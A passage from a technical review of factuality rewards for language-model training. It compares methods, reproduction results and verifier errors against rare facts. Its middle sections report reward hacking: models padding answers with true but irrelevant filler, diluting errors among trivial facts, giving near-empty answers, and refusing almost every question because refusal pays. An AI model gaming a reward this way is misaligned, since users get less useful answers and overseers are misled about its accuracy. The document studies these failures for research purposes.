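- **A truthfulness model.** A small model trains on supported and refuted claims and learns to estimate, without looking anything up, how likely a claim is to be true.

During training, another model compares each response with the checklist and marks every checklist fact as consistent, contradicted or missing. Checklist recall is the share of all these facts that the response states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share calculated without the missing facts. The truthfulness model scores every claim in the response, including those outside the checklist, and the program averages the scores.

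Suppose a checklist has 20 facts, and a response states 12 correctly, contradicts two and omits six. Recall is 12/20 = 0.60 and precision is 12/14 = 0.86. If the truthfulness score averages 0.70, the main version of the reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.60) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.86) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70) = 0.71$$

plus smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

These are the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The recall and precision figures come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and the win rates from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers on many topics:

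| Factual reward | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the highest precision but the least informative answers. Rewarding factual precision has a similar effect when a fact-checker supplies the verdicts. The checklist counteracts this by rewarding the model for including facts.

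A simpler reward can achieve much of what KLCF does. Li and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason. Trained with a FActScore reward, it reached an F1@64 of 0.504 on LongFact. Adding a bonus for the number of claims raised this to 0.685, compared with 0.692 for KLCF. KLCF has a clearer advantage in speed. With parallel processing, it scored a response in 2.0 seconds without any searches, while VeriScore took 10.9 seconds. KLCF's preparation took 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results in later runs.

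The checklist contains only facts that the starting model mentioned in at least one of its eight answers and that Wikipedia supports. If the model mentions a true fact in 5% of its answers, the fact has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of the eight. A fact missing from the checklist does not count towards recall, so its reward depends on the truthfulness model. That model never trained on claims that Wikipedia had too little evidence to judge, so its scores for such claims are extrapolations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tying the reward to the starting model's knowledge could reinforce the model's errors and prevents it from learning new facts.

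### CorVer: counting words in Wikipedia

In *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) replaced verification with a count. Their method, CorVer, uses a model with half a billion parameters to extract one subject and one object from each sentence. It then counts how often their main words occur within a 1,000-token window in Wikipedia, and gives a higher reward for a higher count.

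To test whether the count predicts truth, the researchers labelled 700 sentences by hand. The middle two percentages below follow from the differences they report between groups:

| Count | Reward for the sentence | Correct sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 23% |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 | about 53% |
| 5 to 19 | 0 | about 70–73% |
| 20 or more | +0.1 | 81% |

The count is informative, but a penalty based on it will often be wrong. Almost a quarter of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, and so were about half of those with a count from 1 to 4. CorVer also ignores the relation between subject and object, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA" and "Jensen Huang sued NVIDIA" would get the same reward.

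Fan and colleagues kept these rewards small so that they wouldn't outweigh the reward for the final answer. That reward is +2 if the answer matches a reference answer and −1 if it is wrong or the model declines to answer, so CorVer still needs questions with known answers.

They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on five sets of questions, and accuracy improved in all 30 combinations. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they also trained with each part of the reward separately, keeping a reward for the correct format:

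| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.9% | 40.7% | 28.9% |
| Reward for the final answer | 71.3% | 45.9% | 34.6% |
| Reward for word counts | 76.1% | 42.6% | 31.7% |
| Both | 76.5% | 48.3% | 35.3% |

The word counts account for almost all of the gain on TriviaQA, while the reference answers account for most of it on PopQA. Giving each sentence its own reward was important, as accuracy on TriviaQA was only 72.9% when the researchers averaged the counts into one reward for the whole response. In another test, on a smaller model, they extracted every subject–object pair in a sentence and used the lowest count. This shortened the model's answers to about a quarter of their usual length.

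Training with CorVer took 3.2 hours on average, compared with 14.5 to 29.5 hours for four methods that call a neural verifier or an outside service. CorVer was also more accurate in 18 of 20 comparisons, but the other methods ran with reduced settings because of the resources they need, so that result is weak evidence about which reward is better at equal scale.

Correct sentences about obscure subjects can have low corpus counts because Wikipedia has little text about those subjects. Fan and colleagues had expected a corpus count to avoid a weakness of neural verifiers, which tend to lack information about the same obscure subjects as the model in training. On PopQA, a 13-billion-parameter model gained 3.7 points on the quarter of questions with the least-viewed subjects and 9.0 points on the quarter with the most-viewed. The Llama model gained 5.5 and 7.5 points, respectively.

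## Do the gains survive independent tests, and how do models game the reward?

In the first independent test, most of the published gains shrank or disappeared. Amatya and colleagues, who also audited VeriScore in the same study, rebuilt five methods for making models more factual. They followed each method's own recipe as closely as they could, then applied all five to the same model. None of the methods' published results could be reproduced in full, and on the common benchmark no method clearly beat the untrained model. But the researchers used much smaller training budgets than the original developers, so the study is better evidence of weaknesses in the rewards than of what full training can achieve.

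### The five methods

- **FLAME.** Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, first identify the instructions that call for a factual answer. For these, the model trains on its own answers, then with DPO on pairs that a fact-checker has ranked by factual precision.
- **FactAlign.** *FactAlign* uses a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each response. A response is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence is good only if the evidence supports every claim in it.
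- **KnowRL.** Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, extend the reward to the facts in a model's reasoning. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Format adds or subtracts a point, and supported facts in the reasoning earn partial credit when the answer is wrong.
- **FactGRPO.** This is the study's name for the method that Chen and colleagues built on VeriScore. Its main version combines the precision term with a relevance bonus of 0.1.
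- **FAITH.** Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sample six answers to each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and whether it answers consistently. They put this estimate into the prompt in words. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a term between −2 and +2 that depends on the estimate. The method is unrelated to the two called FaithRL.

FLAME trains a model on its own answers because of a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's biographies had a FActScore of 55.4 with retrieval and 39.1 without it. Yet training the model on the biographies written with retrieval lowered its score to 35.7, while training it on those written without retrieval lowered it only to 37.9. Lin and colleagues concluded that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make claims about things it hasn't learned.

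### Published and reproduced results

| | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in biography FActScore over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: gain in F1@100, released 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign: gain in F1@100, retrained 2B model | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
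| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH: gain in precision from reinforcement learning alone | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Several of the failures could be due to differences in setup rather than flaws in the methods. The FLAME team never released its reward models, so Amatya and colleagues substituted their own, and they used a newer judge for the win rate. They retrained FactAlign without its general-purpose preference data. The original developers had also tried this and found no gain, with F1@100 at 61.7 before training and 61.3 after. Amatya and colleagues ran FAITH without its final stage, in which a second model corrects answers using Wikipedia, whereas the published gain of about ten points is for the complete system.

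The FactGRPO result is the least conclusive. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. The average reward rose only from 0.70 in the first 80 steps to 0.72 in the last 80, so the experiment can't show how the model would behave if it had learned to earn a much higher reward.

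### One model for all five methods

For the common benchmark, the researchers trained adapters for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with one run per method. They tested each model on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. The last column counts only supported claims that a language model judged relevant to the request:

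| | SimpleQA correct | TruthfulQA correct | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
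| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant. One was FAITH's biography precision after the relevance filter, which reflects answers a few words long. The other was FactGRPO's rise from 0.325 to 0.342 in the last column, which is not significant if the budget $K$ is 23 instead of 20.

After FactGRPO training, the model answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, but it also answered many more wrongly. Wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% of the questions, while the share it declined to answer fell from 81% to 41%.

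These changes came almost entirely from the first stage of training, in which the models imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, FactGRPO had already lost its 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH its 25. The reward or preference stage then moved accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. FLAME's model scored lower on FLAME's own reward than the untrained model. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of the rewards themselves, at least at this scale.

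FLAME was also at a disadvantage because its model learned from answers written by people and by an older 70-billion-parameter model rather than from its own answers. Lin and colleagues had warned against this practice. The study did not include Binary RAR, so its results don't bear directly on rewards that penalise only contradictions.

### True but irrelevant claims

FactGRPO's precision term, the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, doesn't depend on whether the claims answer the question. Suppose a user asks for a biography of someone the model has little information about. If the response makes ten claims about the person and the evidence supports four, the term is 4/11, or 0.36. If the response instead states that the model lacks information and makes 14 true claims about the person's profession, the term is 14/15, or 0.93. The relevance bonus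 of 0.1 is too small to make up the difference.

Amatya and colleagues found such answers in a FactGRPO run without the relevance bonus. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93. The model also answered a request about a humorist called Shaolin with facts about the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

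Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward does score filler too highly, but it is less clear that training taught the model to produce it. Filler appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that wrote long answers (the highest was 46%). The answer about immigration law in Chen and colleagues' early experiment is better evidence that training can teach a model to write filler.

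Filler also inflates precision scores. Removing the claims judged irrelevant lowered the long-answer models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on other requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because the filter also removes many relevant claims.

### Hiding errors among trivial facts

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by adding filler. If a medical answer makes ten claims and two are wrong, the rate is 20%. Adding ten trivial true statements cuts the rate to 10% without correcting either error.

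FactAlign's published results show that a factuality score can rise while answers gain unsupported claims. Training doubled the 2-billion-parameter model's average number of claims per answer, from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, but by these averages the number of unsupported claims per answer nearly doubled, from about 15 to about 28. This isn't pure gaming, because the prompts asked for as much detail as possible and the added claims weren't necessarily trivial.

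### Very short answers

Precision can also reward a model for saying almost nothing. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right about one fact and a 60% chance for each of nine others. Stating only the first gives an expected precision of 0.95, while stating all ten gives 0.64. The extra 1 in FactGRPO's denominator changes these values to 0.48 and 0.58, so the longer answer scores higher.

The FAITH model is the extreme case. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They had the highest precision in the study but averaged only 0.4 supported claims each, which is a recall of 2% with a budget of 20 claims.

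The answers had already shrunk to three words when the model learned to imitate the short reference answers of quiz datasets, and reinforcement learning left their length unchanged, so the reward probably did not cause the brevity. But the reward did not discourage it either, because it counts an answer as correct if the answer contains the reference answer or is contained in it, so "Huang" would pass for "Jensen Huang".

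Biographies are also a harsh test for this method, because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions. Amatya and colleagues reply that the paper presents FAITH as a general way to improve factuality. The result shows that the method doesn't transfer to long answers, but not that it fails at the short answers it was built for.

### Refusals

With KnowRL's reward, a model that has a probability $p$ of answering correctly can expect

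$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

from an attempt, and 1 from a refusal. Refusing therefore pays better whenever $p$ is below 2/3. On SimpleQA, where these models are right about 2% of the time, an attempt is worth −0.94.

The released KnowRL model behaves accordingly. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues found:

| | Before training | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
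| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The model's accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled, although its correct answers fell from nine to two. With only 35 attempts, one more correct answer would have raised the accuracy to 8.6%. Many users would welcome the refusals, which removed 407 wrong answers and seven correct ones. But the higher accuracy is not evidence that the model knows more. FLAME's model showed a milder version of this pattern on the common benchmark. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, while its correct answers fell from 34 to 32 in 1,000.

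Whether a model learns to refuse nearly every question depends on the training set-up. Four of Amatya and colleagues' own KnowRL runs ended with refusal rates of at least 97%. These runs either skipped the initial stage of imitating example answers or used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper. A run with the initial stage and the paper's learning rate kept refusals at 0.2%. All the runs used the same reward formula, so a low refusal rate during training doesn't show that the incentive to refuse has gone.

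The FAITH model had the opposite problem and almost never refused, even though the method estimated that 17% to 56% of the questions in each dataset were beyond the model's knowledge. This may be because the extra term in the formula, as Dong and colleagues write it, depends only on the question. It adds the same amount to every response to a question, so it can't change which response scores best, and a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer.

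### How Baichuan-M3's developers responded

Developers have met the same problems in Baichuan-M3, an openly available medical model with 235 billion parameters that is meant for practical use (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Baichuan-M3*). Its training reward has two parts. The first is a task score, from 0 to 1, that measures how well an answer meets a list of clinical criteria. The second comes from a fact-checker that extracts the answer's claims, searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

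The team added the fact-checker because the previous model had learned to earn extra points by including rarer clinical details, which made hallucinations more likely. If the hallucination rate is just subtracted from the task score, models can lower that rate by adding true but unimportant statements or by leaving out useful content that might be wrong.

#### Weighting the claims

To counter dilution, the program groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. Each remaining claim $k$ gets a weight $w_k$, which is its highest similarity in meaning to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is

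$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $b_k$ is 1 for a refuted or uncertain claim and 0 for a supported one. A true claim for which the search finds too little evidence therefore costs as much as a false one of the same weight.

Suppose an answer makes four medical claims, each with a weight of 0.8, and one is wrong. The answer also includes ten rewordings of the advice to drink plenty of water. A simple count gives a hallucination rate of 1/14, or 7%. Grouping the ten rewordings into one claim with a weight of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.8/4.1, or 20%.

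The formula offers much less protection against ten *different* trivial facts. If each has a weight of 0.9, the penalty falls back to 0.8/12.2, or 7%. The developers intend the weights to penalise errors in core diagnostic statements more heavily, but similarity to a sentence doesn't measure medical importance. A platitude that fills a whole sentence can match it almost perfectly, while a drug dose in a long sentence with several other facts may match less well.

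Similarity also causes errors when the checker saves searches by reusing old verdicts for new claims that seem equivalent. This cut search requests by about 85%, but Dou and colleagues acknowledge that two claims with slightly different doses can be treated as the same. Grouping claims by similarity carries the same risk.

#### Penalising only competent answers

To prevent excessive caution, the system applies the penalty only to answers that already do well on the task:

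$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50\,(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)}}$$

The penalty for unsupported details is almost zero when the task score is below 0.75 and applies almost in full above 0.95. The model can therefore learn to give complete answers before the penalty has much effect.

This gate has a side effect that follows from the formula. For an answer with $R_{\text{fact}} = -0.2$, the rewards are:

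| Task score | λ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

An answer with a task score of 0.80 gets a higher reward than an equally inaccurate one that scores 0.90. Whenever the penalty exceeds 0.08, a better answer gets a lower reward over some range of task scores, so a model could gain by doing slightly worse on the clinical criteria. This may not affect most answers, since on average about 8% of claims were refuted or uncertain without the factuality reward and under 5% with it.

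#### Reported results

| | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factuality reward nearly halved the share of refuted claims and lowered the score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria, by about one point. In a separate comparison, Dou and colleagues started from an earlier version of the model and tried three rewards. Rewarding the task score alone produced the highest HealthBench score, about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the hallucination rate rose to 8%. A fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but severely damaged performance. The weighted and gated penalty reduced the rate to about 3.5% and kept the HealthBench score near 0.665.

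The comparison suggests that the two changes together prevent most of the damage from excessive caution, although it doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from that of the gate. The evidence on dilution is weaker because the developers don't report how many claims the answers contained before and after training, so part of the fall in hallucination rate could come from added trivial facts. The evaluation uses the same kind of fact-checker as the training, but with a stronger model to extract the claims and fresh searches instead of stored verdicts. These differences guard against some of the training checker's errors, but not against any that both versions share.

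## Why are correct but unusual answers penalised?

Checkers reject correct answers for four main reasons:

| Cause | Example of a correct answer at risk | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| The source leaves the fact out | A summary adds a politician's job title to the name in the article | Summarisation and Wikipedia biographies |
| The search misses the evidence | A claim about a little-known church | Mostly search and question answering, with some evidence from fact-checking |
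| The verifier relies on what it learned in training | A claim about an event that happened after its training | NLI first, then fact-checking |
| The answer has an unexpected form | An inequality where the answer key has an interval | Mathematics |

Unusual answers are more exposed to all four, because little text mentions a rare fact and few training examples resemble it.

### True facts that the source leaves out

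Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 800 summaries of BBC articles written by BART, an early summarisation model. They labelled every name, date and number:

| Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The article supports it | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
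| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the 862 details absent from the articles were true. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. A module that tests whether the article supports each detail would penalise both the title and the first name. The share of details that were true may be higher, because the annotators counted a detail as non-factual when they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

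Maynez and colleagues had found a much lower share of true additions, but they used a different model and judged whole summaries for factuality, so one false detail could outweigh a true one in the same sentence.

Cao and colleagues also built a classifier to tell true additions from false ones. It compares the probability a language model assigns to a name with and without the article. If the article barely raises the probability, the name is more likely to be false. The classifier labelled 91% of the details correctly, compared with 81% for a word-overlap rule. But a true name that is rare in the model's training data may also get a low probability, so the classifier could wrongly label unusual facts as false.

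Human-written text has the same gaps. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) found that 19.3% of the claims in the opening sections of biographies had no support in the rest of the article, often because they gave dates and places of birth or death. In the main text, 26.5% of claims had no support in their cited sources.

### Evidence that the search misses

Many fact-checkers search with a dense retriever, which turns queries and passages into vectors and ranks passages by similarity. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that an early dense retriever worked well for the people and places with the most Wikipedia links but much less well for rarer ones. The keyword formula BM25 was less sensitive to rarity.

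In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for subjects that retrievers consistently miss. For each subject, they mixed its Wikipedia introduction with about 800 unrelated ones, then searched using the introduction of a related topic, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church. Contriever, a widely used retriever, ranked the right subject in its top 50 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Searching for a claim should work better, because the claim names the subject.

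The misses were also predictable, which matters more for training. For eight retrievers, a simple model estimated from a subject's vector alone how often the subject would be found, and its estimates correlated with the real rates at 0.64 to 0.78. A fact-checker that uses such a retriever will therefore tend to miss the same subjects, and true claims about them will keep losing reward.

Retrievers can also favour one correct answer over another. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they gave to a question. They measured how strongly the language model inside each retriever preferred the usual answer. In all eight retrievers, the stronger this preference was, the higher the sentence with the usual answer tended to rank (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The preference for familiar answers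 also appeared in a separate test where every answer was valid.

Avigad and colleagues used short template sentences and did not test fact-checkers. The bias should matter less when the claim is the query, as in VeriScore, because the query contains the unusual answer. It could matter more for JointCQ, whose queries leave out the doubtful detail.

Two studies found gaps in the evidence that fact-checkers use. Song and colleagues inspected 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers, half of which VeriScore had rejected. The search results omitted some part of the rejected claims, such as a link between Japan's Meiji era and stuffed tigers, but did not directly contradict them. The researchers concluded that search snippets are often not enough to tell whether such a claim is a hallucination. *Multi-FAct* (2024) ran FActScore with Wikipedia articles in several languages and found that longer articles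 gave more accurate scores. True claims about people with short articles are therefore more likely to be rejected.

### Verdicts that come from training

Even with the right passage, a language model may judge a claim by what it learned in training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a model is more likely to label a claim as entailed by a text if the claim appears to be in the model's training data, which they called attestation bias. They replaced each text with a random statement about the same people or things, so that it no longer supported the claim. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were still about twice as likely to label a claim as entailed if they had separately labelled it true.

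That experiment measured false acceptances of familiar claims. A second one measured false rejections of unfamiliar ones. The researchers swapped the names in each pair for others of the same type, which leaves the logic unchanged. "India exports tons of rice" supports "India exports rice", and the same holds for Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies. The models nevertheless accepted fewer valid inferences:

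| | Original names | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 63.8% | 53.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 66.5% | 55.3% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 58.7% | 52.4% |

Recall was lowest with common names, so correct but surprising claims about well-known people may be the most likely to be wrongly penalised. Telling the models to ignore their prior knowledge made little difference.

When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders, the models were 1.6 to 2 times as likely to accept an unsupported claim if its wording was more common than the premise's. An accurate paraphrase in rarer words doesn't get this advantage. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes attestation bias to pretraining rather than to flaws in NLI datasets, which suggests that cleaning those datasets won't remove it.

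#### Later tests in fact-checking

The most direct evidence comes from Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had not seen in training, and kept those that the models called false without evidence. They then supplied accurate evidence. In a separate test with older claims, they supplied false evidence to models that had confidently given the right verdict:

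| Verifier | True new claims still rejected with accurate evidence | Confident correct verdicts lost to false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

Four of the seven models rejected between 40% and 75% of these true claims, and Phi-4 rejected slightly more. Llama 3 8B rejected very few, but it also followed false evidence most readily. These figures cover only claims the models had initially got wrong, so they overstate how often the models would reject new claims in general. The models are also dated, and Sun and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 balanced the two risks much better than the smaller ones.

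Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, removed the sentences a verifier had cited and had it check the claim again. Without that evidence, the verifier should abstain. On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the removal. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with evidence raised its accuracy from 83% to 96%, but the fine-tuned model kept 89% of that accuracy without the cited evidence.

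Some of these verdicts could be legitimate, because other sentences in the document may support the same claim. That can't explain most of them, since a version that also trained on examples without the evidence kept less than 1% of them. But on Climate-FEVER, where the evidence is isolated sentences, this version's accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. All the test claims were either supported or refuted, so it may have abstained too often when a verdict needed some background knowledge.

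A model's existing biases can also affect the search for evidence. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studied a fact-checker that writes a document about the claim, then uses it to find evidence. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting document for a claim it judged false. Asking for a supporting, refuting or neutral document changed about half of the evidence found, but the final verdicts stayed fairly stable.

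### Right answers in an unexpected form

The best measurements of this cause come from mathematics, where a program compares the final answer with an answer key. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that a popular rule-based checker had rejected and had two language models recheck them. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and the researchers confirmed all but one of a sample of 200. The most common problem was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

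The same checker also gave misleading rewards during training on 5,000 difficult problems. About 20% of the sampled responses were correct answers that it rejected. Early in training, it rejected every response to half of the problems, while the language models rejected every response to only 35%. So on 15% of the problems, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but received no reward.

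Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct maths answers on average, but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. The rejection rate for factual questions may be closer to the science figure, since their answers also vary more in wording. In another study they reviewed, a verifier without an answer key rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

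Fact-checking has no equivalent of the TinyV audit, but verifiers have wrongly rejected paraphrases and clinical synonyms, which suggests a similar problem. However, unusual wording is harder to distinguish from unusual meaning in factual answers than in mathematics.

### Why more flags are wrong as models improve

How many flags are wrong depends on how many claims were false to begin with. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 10% are false. The checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It then flags 90 false claims and 90 true ones, so half of its flags are wrong. With the same error rates, a more accurate model gives these results:

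| False claims | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 21% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 84% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

The checker gets no worse from one row to the next, but it has fewer false claims to find. In practice, the checker's error rates may also change, because a better model's mistakes can be harder to spot and its true claims more obscure. In the audit of VeriScore, 65% of rejections were correct judged against the search results, but the text came from weak models.

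A checker probably flags true claims more often when they are unusual. Suppose a tenth of all true claims are unusual, and the checker flags 46% of those but only 6% of the ordinary ones. Its overall false rejection rate is 10%, but unusual claims make up 46% of the true claims it flags.

### How training shrinks an unusual answer

A perfect binary verifier preserves the balance between correct answers, as the earlier derivation showed. An imperfect one need not. If the verifier accepts answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the expected reward is $a(y)$, and the optimum becomes

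$$p_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{a(y)/\beta}$$

In the example from that derivation, again with $\beta = 0.5$, three verifiers that never accept a wrong answer lead to different optima:

| | Start | Perfect verifier | Rejects 10% of all correct answers at random | Accepts 98% of common and 65% of unusual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Unusual correct | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.085 |
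| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the last column, the weights are $0.5e^{1.96} = 3.55$, $0.1e^{1.3} = 0.37$ and 0.40. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the shares. The unusual answer falls below its starting share of 10% even though the verifier accepts it about two times in three. It would need an acceptance rate of about 74% to keep that share.

The verifier in the last column also looks better by average error rate, because it rejects only 7.5% of the starting model's correct answers, compared with 10% for the random one. The damage would not show up in overall accuracy either, because the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 91%.

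A weaker KL penalty makes the effect much stronger. The odds of the common answer against the unusual one start at 5 to 1 and grow by a factor of $e^{0.33/\beta}$. That gives about 10 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 136 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the unusual answer's share falls to 0.7%. These figures are for the optimum, and real training may stop well before reaching it.

### Random and systematic errors in training

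Random errors are usually less harmful than systematic ones, but models differ in how many they tolerate. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of maths questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a study with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Hou found that flipping 10% of verdicts did almost no harm, but when 30% were flipped, the two runs kept only 61% and 83% of the gain at a comparable point in training.

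Random errors tend to cancel out only if they are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on about 25,000 groups of eight answers to the same maths problem. The correlation between errors in a group was 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much independent information as

$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

verdicts. Errors clustered strongly for square roots and intervals and hardly at all for answers with units. Part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of each problem, which Xin did not separate from the form of the answer.

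Under GRPO, correlated false rejections can remove the training signal from a whole group. If they affect only one form of the answer, they can instead train the policy to avoid that form.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* shows the second effect under controlled conditions. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting marker. The models stopped using the marker and eventually became almost as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker. The researchers therefore conclude that systematic false rejections delay learning, but that a model can't improve in a domain where the checker rejects everything.

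This result is less reassuring for facts than for arithmetic. A model can write a number in another format without changing its value. But if the checker rejects a rare fact because the search can't find it, rewording won't help, and the easiest way to earn the reward is to leave the fact out. The experiment measured only whether answers were correct, so it would not have detected a loss of variety.

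Even in mathematics, the delay can be permanent in practice. According to Gupta and Joshi, training in the TinyV study ended at an average score of 51.8 with the uncorrected checker and 54.5 when a small model reinstated wrongly rejected answers. Another study trained a model on wrong reference answers taken from its own errors. The model then became less likely to get at least one of several attempts right, which suggests that it had lost some of its alternatives. However, that study tested wrong answer keys. Few other studies cover factual claims; most of the reviewed work is on mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

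### The case for penalising unsupported claims

Many unsupported claims are false, and a penalty removes those too. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) examined 40 reasoning steps that had no support in the retrieved evidence and found that 19 were not factual and 21 were correct. The additions that Cao and colleagues checked split similarly, while most of those in the earlier study by Maynez and colleagues were false.

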